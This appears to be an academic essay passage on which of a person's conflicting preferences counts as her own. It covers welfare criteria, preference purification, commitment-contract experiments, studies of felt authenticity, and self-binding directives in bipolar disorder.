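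Bernheim and Rangel propose doing without a true ranking. On their criterion, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, in any relevant circumstance, including different times of choosing and different ways of presenting the options. Where her choices conflict, the criterion leaves the options unranked. They show that the criterion never ranks options in a circle, and that any criterion that draws more distinctions sometimes overrules what the person chooses.

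At every time, the viewer would choose one episode over none if those were her only options. But if she is sophisticated and has to decide in steps, she watches nothing, even though one episode is among the possible outcomes. These choices conflict, so the criterion can rank one episode above none only if we leave out decisions made in steps. Either way, it doesn't rank one episode against two, because she chooses differently between them at t1 and t2.

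The longer the delay, the harder it is to rank two plans. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in the present-bias model, one plan is unambiguously better than another only if it still comes out ahead when we multiply its rewards by β once for every period of delay and the other plan's future rewards by β only once in total. In the earlier example, this reduces 15 units on day 11 to 15 × 0.5¹¹, or less than 0.01, while 10 units on day 10 still count as 5 from day 0. The later reward would have to be more than 10,240 units to be unambiguously better.

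The test is demanding because it counts every way of dividing a decision into steps, including those that present the person with a new temptation each day. Bernheim and Rangel accept that it may give little guidance on long-term matters such as retirement unless we exclude some choices.

Some economists suggest excluding a choice when the person has misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We can treat this as a mistake without assuming a hidden preference, because the visitors choose differently when they pay attention. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar case about addiction. They cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user encounters things associated with the drug, and conclude that choices made away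 from those things are a better guide.

If the viewer keeps watching because she tells herself that two hours' work will take twenty minutes, we can exclude her choice at t2 on the same ground. If she sees clearly what she is giving up, that ground for excluding her choice is gone, and the criterion doesn't settle whether she should stop. In that case, a colleague who is thinking of taking the remote can't claim that all her choices support him.

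### Joe in the cafeteria

Economists who want a definite answer often try to work out what a person would have chosen if nothing had gone wrong in her thinking. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues think this approach treats a person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that stops the agent from acting on them.

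One way to test whether people have true preferences is to imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. If Joe has a true preference, SuperReasoner should choose the same item however the counter is arranged.

But SuperReasoner may have no decisive reason to choose either the fruit or the cake. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for trading health against enjoyment. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever item is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would violate by taking it. If we insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, he can adopt one arbitrarily, but it isn't a preference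 that Joe already has.

The mention of complete self-control causes a particular problem in temptation cases. With complete self-control, the viewer could do whatever she judged best. But at t2 she may judge that watching two episodes is best, and then her self-control would help her keep watching, for instance by ignoring a phone reminder. Saying that complete self-control would make her stop assumes that her judgement at t1 is the one that counts.

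The inner agent is also hard to find in psychology. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but Infante and colleagues doubt that the reflective kind is the inner agent. They argue that it probably evolved to help with problems that automatic thinking can't handle. We have no reason to assume that it could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

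Infante and colleagues' argument leaves open that people sometimes have true preferences. They accept that a household makes a mistake by its own standards if it wants to pay less for the same electricity but is confused by complicated tariffs. They also allow that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit. Thoma's view withstands their argument for similar reasons. It requires only that the viewer's concerns sometimes favour one option clearly enough for her ranking to be wrong, not that there is a perfect chooser inside her. Infante and colleagues' objection applies when economists assume without evidence that a person's concerns favour one option this clearly.

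Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is usually understood as coherence among a person's attitudes. Economists can then ask which preferences would fit together, without imagining an agent who already has them. This avoids the strange psychology but may not identify a single answer. The viewer could make her rankings coherent by preferring one episode all afternoon or by preferring two all afternoon.

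### Values-based preferences

Since coherence doesn't settle which preference should count, economists might look to the person's values. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, supposes that Joe is committed to his own health. He cares about it, thinks he has good reasons to, and still approves of caring about it when he reflects. The commitment lasts from one situation to the next, and he uses it to plan how he will eat. When he sticks to such a plan, his choices express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences. Because the commitment is part of Joe's actual psychology, these preferences don't depend on an imaginary SuperReasoner.

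DesRoches thinks people with such commitments should be resolute but may sometimes eat cake. Joe's plan may include a few unhealthy meals. He may also reconsider his values and give the plan up. He may even make an exception when a wish is strong enough, which DesRoches judges by a test adapted from Gauthier. Joe should ask whether, at the moment of choice, he would be willing to act on every wish as strong as this one. If so, he may act on it now, and otherwise he should keep to his plan.

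Like Gauthier's "vanishing point" preferences, this test distinguishes the viewer, who would lose too many afternoons, from the woman in labour. It doesn't assume that a brief preference is worse than a lasting one, and both the viewer and the woman can apply it at the time.

However, the test is open to Thoma's objection that a person can favour a rule and still favour an exception today. DesRoches imagines Joe making a hundred choices between cake and fruit. Each time, Joe wants cake, but he would always rather have fruit a hundred times than cake a hundred times. DesRoches concludes that it would be irrational for him to act on each passing wish. Yet at each choice, Joe most wants cake now and fruit on the other 99 occasions.

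Values are also often too general to settle a particular choice. As DesRoches reports, Infante and colleagues add that Joe may care about life's small pleasures as well as his health, and think there is a place for spontaneity. He may find the cake more important in the cafeteria and his waistline more important in front of the mirror. His commitment to health rules out eating cake at every meal, but it doesn't determine what he should eat today. Likewise, the viewer can be committed to her work and still wonder whether it can wait this afternoon.

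DesRoches accepts that the theory covers only people who have such commitments, and treats acting on them as evidence that someone is better off, not as what being better off consists in. With these limits, the proposal plausibly answers the claim that nobody has true preferences. A viewer who has cared about a project for years and has planned her breaks around it has more than a ranking that happens to return at t3.

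### Who wants to be bound

If people regard their earlier preferences as their own, we might expect them to accept restrictions that protect those preferences. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by the economist Marco Casari, in which people chose between $100 sooner and $110 later. About 65% switched to the sooner payment as it came closer. Of those who switched, 61.5% committed themselves to the later payment when this was free, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2. Accepting a free commitment is weak evidence that someone strongly wants it, since people who hardly care either way may also accept. The drop at $2 suggests that most of these people did not expect their later choice to harm them much.

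Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested commitment with real savings in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings target of their choice. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was the only thing it added. Of those offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one. According to Lipman and Pesendorfer, savings rose significantly compared with a control group. Women whose survey answers showed preference reversals were more likely to accept the offer, but there was no significant relationship among men.

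These clients seem to have wanted protection, but not necessarily from themselves, since a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for money. People who choose a restriction may also choose a bad one. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which people on low incomes could open an account that required regular deposits and let them set their own penalty for missing one. The accounts greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set penalties too small to make them keep up the deposits.

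Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, examined whether people who accept commitments are aware of a self-control problem. They studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest over four weeks. Members chose between receiving $80 whatever they did and receiving $80 only if they went to the gym a certain number of times. The second option could never pay more, so it made sense only as a way to put pressure on oneself. Even so, 64% chose it for a target of 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Members who were randomly assigned the conditional payment for 12 visits went about 3.5 more times.

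Carrera and colleagues then offered the reverse contract, which paid the $80 only if members went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. People who accepted contracts to exercise more were also more likely to accept contracts to exercise less. About half of them did, according to the version of the study accepted for publication in 2021.

Many of the gym members chose both a contract to go more and a contract to go less, though a person could hardly have good reason to want both. Carrera and colleagues found that simple confusion between the two kinds of contract did not explain the pattern. They suggest that people value complicated incentives imprecisely, and that some may feel pressure to accept an offer. The pattern is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer a person's commitment ranking from her choices, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where choosing to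 be bound reveals what she would like to be held to.

Refusing a commitment can be just as hard to interpret. A member who wants to exercise more may refuse because she might fall ill and lose $80. If she knows that her self-control is poor, she has another reason to refuse, because she expects to miss the target and pay the penalty. Carrera and colleagues tested this by showing some members their past attendance and telling them that people at the gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. These members became more aware of their present bias and were less likely to accept contracts to exercise more.

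A subtler measure, based on how much members valued a higher payment per visit, gave clearer results. Suppose a member expects to make 8 visits and we raise her payment by $1 per visit. If she cares only about the money, the increase should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more than that, she presumably values the way it will change her behaviour. On average, members valued this change at between $1.78 and $3.00 per extra visit. So, on the whole, they wanted to exercise more in future than they expected to. But how much a member valued the change did not predict whether she accepted a commitment contract.

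Carrera and colleagues estimated that members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. Using these figures, they calculated that the contracts made the people who accepted them worse off on average, by $7.91 for the 8-visit target, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. Many members missed their targets and lost the money, while others put off going and then crowded too many visits into the final days. The calculations count the value that members lose through present bias as a harm they do to themselves. This assumes that the long-run preference is the right standard, so the results can't be used to justify that standard. But they show that even by that standard, people who try to enforce their stable preferences may end up worse off than if they had left themselves free.

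## What people say about which preference is their own

The gym members' choices did not clearly show what they wanted to be held to. Psychologists have asked people directly whether giving in to temptation or resisting it feels more like their true self. Psychiatric researchers have asked people with bipolar disorder whether doctors should overrule them if they later refuse a treatment they now want, which many of them can foresee doing.

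### Restraint, indulgence and feeling true to oneself

Kokkoris, Hoelzl and Alós-Ferrer (2019), in *True to which self?*, ran two pilot studies and nine main studies, with 3,264 participants in total, on how satisfied people are with resisting temptation or giving in to it. They expected this to depend on "lay rationalism", the tendency to rely on reason more than feelings when making decisions. WU Vienna's press release *Der Versuchung widerstehen?* (2019) describes two of the designs. In a laboratory study, dieting students chose between chocolate and carrots, then answered questions about their feelings. In another study, people in the United States kept a diary for a week shortly before Easter, recording each day's temptations and how they had felt.

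Kokkoris, Hoelzl and Alós-Ferrer report three experiments in *Losing self-control but finding myself* (2017). Choosing the indulgent option increased satisfaction and authenticity, the feeling of being true to oneself, among people who decide mainly by feeling, and reduced both among people who decide mainly by reason. The more people relied on reason, the more satisfied they were with restraint. The researchers attribute this pattern to authenticity.

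The 2019 paper also rules out two simpler explanations. People's general level of self-control did not account for the pattern, and people did not feel true to themselves merely because they were acting as they usually do. The second finding matters because a stable preference is often the one a person usually acts on. A viewer who trusts her feelings and stops after one episode on most days might still feel more like herself on the day she watches two.

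Kokkoris suggests in the press release that people who trust their feelings experience restraint as suppressing their needs and so betraying themselves. On this view, someone who eats the chocolate may have decided against self-control, rather than lost it, because she wanted to stay true to herself. The results don't establish this, since a person can feel authentic after eating chocolate without having eaten it in order to be authentic.

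Suppose two viewers have the same rankings at t1, t2 and t3, but one trusts her reason and the other trusts her feelings. If the results carry over, the first will feel true to herself when she stops, and the second will when she keeps watching. But the second viewer's trust in her feelings can be a lasting attitude that shapes her decisions. If it amounts to a policy of counting what she feels at the time as a reason, Bratman's account might give that policy agential authority. One of her stable attitudes would then support her momentary preference.

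The dieters chose for themselves, so those who took the chocolate may have cared less about their diets to begin with. The dieters also described their feelings soon after choosing, and people's regrets about restraint can change over the years.

### Judging oneself and judging other people

The viewer and her colleague may disagree about which preference is really hers. In *Authentic for Thee But Not for Me*, Garrison, Rivera and colleagues (2023) found that people judging hypothetical scenarios saw impulsive actions as more authentic in others and self-control as more authentic in themselves. A colleague who sees the viewer start a second episode might therefore think this shows what she is really like, while she would say that stopping does.

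Part of the explanation is that people tend to see good behaviour as authentic, and self-control was usually the better behaviour in these scenarios. Garrison and colleagues reduced the effect of this tendency by describing the same behaviour as impulsive to some participants and as controlled to others. Participants then judged the impulsive version more authentic, but only in other people. When the researchers pooled their studies and adjusted for how positive each behaviour was, participants judged impulsive actions more authentic overall, especially in others. People may therefore identify with their own self-control partly because they approve of it.

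*The Head, Heart, and Soul* examines the influence of approval more closely in four experiments with 3,399 American adults. In the first, 1,199 people judged what they or someone else truly preferred when "gut" and "head" disagreed. Some choices were morally neutral, such as whether to buy a sandwich, and others were about whether to do something wrong, such as steal one.

According to *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*, participants were slightly more likely to think a person truly wanted to do something if the gut favoured it than if the head did, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They were much less likely to think so if the act was wrong, a much larger difference of 0.91 standard deviations. They were especially unwilling to believe that they themselves truly wanted to do wrong.

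Participants' views about which part of a person reveals her true preference also depended on which part favoured the wrong act. When the gut favoured it, an estimated 51% said the head revealed her true preference and 15% said the gut. When the head favoured it, 46% said the gut and 15% said the head. But people do not seem to realise how much their moral views affect these judgements. When the researchers asked 200 other people what generally reveals a true preference in moral decisions, 56% chose gut instinct, 30% chose careful thought, and only 11.5% chose whatever is good or right.

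A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog considers someone who is drawn both to take heroin and to refrain. People tend to say that the pull towards heroin is not part of her true self, whichever of the two desires she herself rejects. The post argues from this that people are not just respecting her own view of her desires, which might seem to be the explanation because someone who is drawn to do wrong often wishes she weren't.

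Watching a second episode is hardly a moral matter, so we can't infer from these results exactly what people would say about the viewer. But a colleague who thinks hard work is a virtue might well conclude that she really wants to work, even if he knows no more about her concerns than she does. His confidence would then be evidence about his values rather than hers.

### Asking to be overruled

In psychiatry, whether doctors treat a person against her will can depend on which preference is her own. Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania or depression, usually with periods of good health in between. During an episode, a person may refuse treatment that she wanted while well, and want it again once she recovers. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, is a document in which she asks doctors in advance to overrule such a refusal.

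In *Why have I not been told about this?*, Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) describe a model by Tania Gergel and Gareth Owen for how such a directive could work in England and Wales. While the person is well, she meets with family or friends and a clinician who knows her. They write down how to tell when she has lost decision-making capacity (the ability to make her own treatment decisions). She might say that when she sleeps three hours a night and starts giving away money, she can no longer judge whether she needs hospital care. She also states what treatment she wants at that point.

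If an episode begins, clinicians use the document to help assess her capacity and decide whether to treat her involuntarily. If they find she has lost capacity, they can admit her to hospital despite her refusal, ideally before the mania has done much damage. When she has recovered and regained capacity, she can review and update the directive.

Some people think a directive should not depend on loss of capacity. Kane proposes that it take effect when the person meets her own description of being at risk. Other models would let doctors follow a directive while she still has capacity, or would put her long-term values above the ones she has when unwell. These other models come closest to saying that a stable preference should prevail because it is stable. The capacity model rests on a much weaker claim, because it sets her refusal aside only when she can no longer make the decision herself.

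### What people with bipolar disorder said

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77%) thought it a good idea for a plan to be binding even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it.

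The survey then asked people to explain their answers, and 565 gave reasons clear enough to analyse. Of these, 82% were in favour, slightly more than among all respondents, partly because undecided people were less likely to give reasons. Many people gave more than one reason, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Reason mentioned | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
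|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is distorted during an episode | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can be valid during an episode | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Greater autonomy or control | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Practical harms, such as unsuitable treatment | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Loss of rights or autonomy | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Difficulty writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

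Supporters mostly argued that illness impairs their thinking, and mentioned the benefits of treatment much less often. One person who had been detained in hospital wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Another described becoming a different person when depressed or manic, and said that this person wanted to die but the well person did not.

Some opponents thought that a decision made during an episode could be as valid as any other. One said that mania was a happy, productive time that moved life forward in ways a hospital stay could not, and that severe depression did far more damage. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed a right to make bad decisions.

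People also objected to directives for reasons that had little to do with which preference was authentic. Some worried that a directive might be out of date or fail to fit the circumstances. One person, whose family was very controlling, was afraid of being committed to a directive forever. A few wanted clinicians to use their own judgement when the time came, which might mean following neither the directive nor the refusal. So people who opposed directives did not necessarily favour the preference a person has during an episode.

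Support for directives may also depend on how much people trust those who would carry them out. Hindley and colleagues found that people who trusted mental health services were more likely to be interested in binding themselves with a doctor's help. So were people who had received compulsory treatment, which suggests that support did not come mainly from people unfamiliar with it.

These figures are a poor guide to what people with bipolar disorder think in general. The combined response rate for patients and carers was 5.61%, and people already interested in planning their care were probably more likely to reply. Most respondents were white British, female and well educated. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement, though Gergel and colleagues intended this wording to prompt critical thought.

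### Illness and ordinary temptation

A bipolar episode resembles a temptation case because the person's preference reverses and later returns. But the viewer can understand her options at t2, compare them and act on her decision. Someone in a severe episode may be unable to make decisions about treatment this way, and many respondents seemed to think a directive should apply only when the person lacks this ability. So their support for directives isn't evidence that they would want an earlier preference to override a later one formed with full capacity. Not every episode removes capacity, and one respondent expected to keep some insight during mania but probably not during psychosis.

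Gergel and colleagues cite an estimate that between a third and a half of people with bipolar disorder attempt suicide at least once, though only eight respondents explicitly described directives as a way to reduce that risk. Even someone who thinks a refusal of treatment is authentic might want doctors to overrule it if this would save the person's life. The risk of suicide can justify intervention without showing which preference is truly the patient's.

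The viewer can also switch off the television herself, whereas a directive authorises other people to detain and treat someone who is refusing. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to involuntary treatment and to assessments of mental capacity, which it considers discriminatory. It also supports people's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues argue that directives could serve that right, because some people, while well, want to use their autonomy to arrange treatment they will later refuse. Opponents can reply that a person refusing treatment is also trying to exercise her autonomy.

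### Whether feeling authentic gives a preference authority

Feeling true to oneself may simply be pleasant. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) review research that links perceived authenticity to well-being. They ask whether we can separate this feeling from other ways of thinking well of oneself, and whether explaining the link requires assuming that a true self exists. They favour an approach that does not assume one. A viewer could therefore be happier on days when she feels authentic even if that feeling revealed nothing about which preference was hers.

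If people call an action authentic largely because they approve of it, the viewer's answer about which preference feels like her own may only repeat her ranking at the time. At t2 she approves of watching on and may say that this is what she really wants, but by t3 she approves of having stopped and may say the opposite. The studies of lay rationalism suggest that such reports also reflect how a person thinks she should make decisions. Someone who trusts her feelings when deciding can still be wrong about what she cares about.

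The bipolar survey is also limited because most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so they judged the dispute from only one of its two standpoints. One supporter of directives described suicidal thoughts that return with each episode and wrote, "I am convinced they are my true desires." When well, the same person was grateful not to have acted on them and wanted others to treat the advance plan as the true wish. If researchers had asked during an episode, they might have received a different but equally sincere answer.

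We can still have good reason to side with the person when she is well. During past episodes, she may have held false beliefs, such as that her family would be better off without her, or been unable to follow a simple explanation of her treatment. If so, she would have evidence that her judgement is unreliable during episodes, like Rioux's Julia, who knows that a drug has probably impaired her arithmetic. Her experience of earlier episodes also makes her better informed than someone planning for a condition she has never had. But this evidence is about how well she thinks during an episode, and it would count against her refusal even if the refusal felt completely authentic.

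Disagreement among respondents is harder to interpret. If people's judgements about themselves count as evidence, the disagreement is evidence against a rule that a momentary preference is never a person's own. If they don't, neither the disagreement nor the 77% majority in favour of directives matters. We can't cite the majority as evidence for stable preferences and dismiss the minority as confused without an independent reason to trust the majority more.

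The minority does not simply reject the authority of stable preferences either. A person who says while well that her decisions during mania should count may hold that view for years. If she does, and her stable preference has authority, then we should respect the decisions she makes when manic, at least as long as she has capacity. A viewer with a lasting policy of trusting her feelings raises the same difficulty. At t1 she prefers to watch one episode, but she may also think, and still think at t3, that what she wants at t2 should decide whether she watches another.
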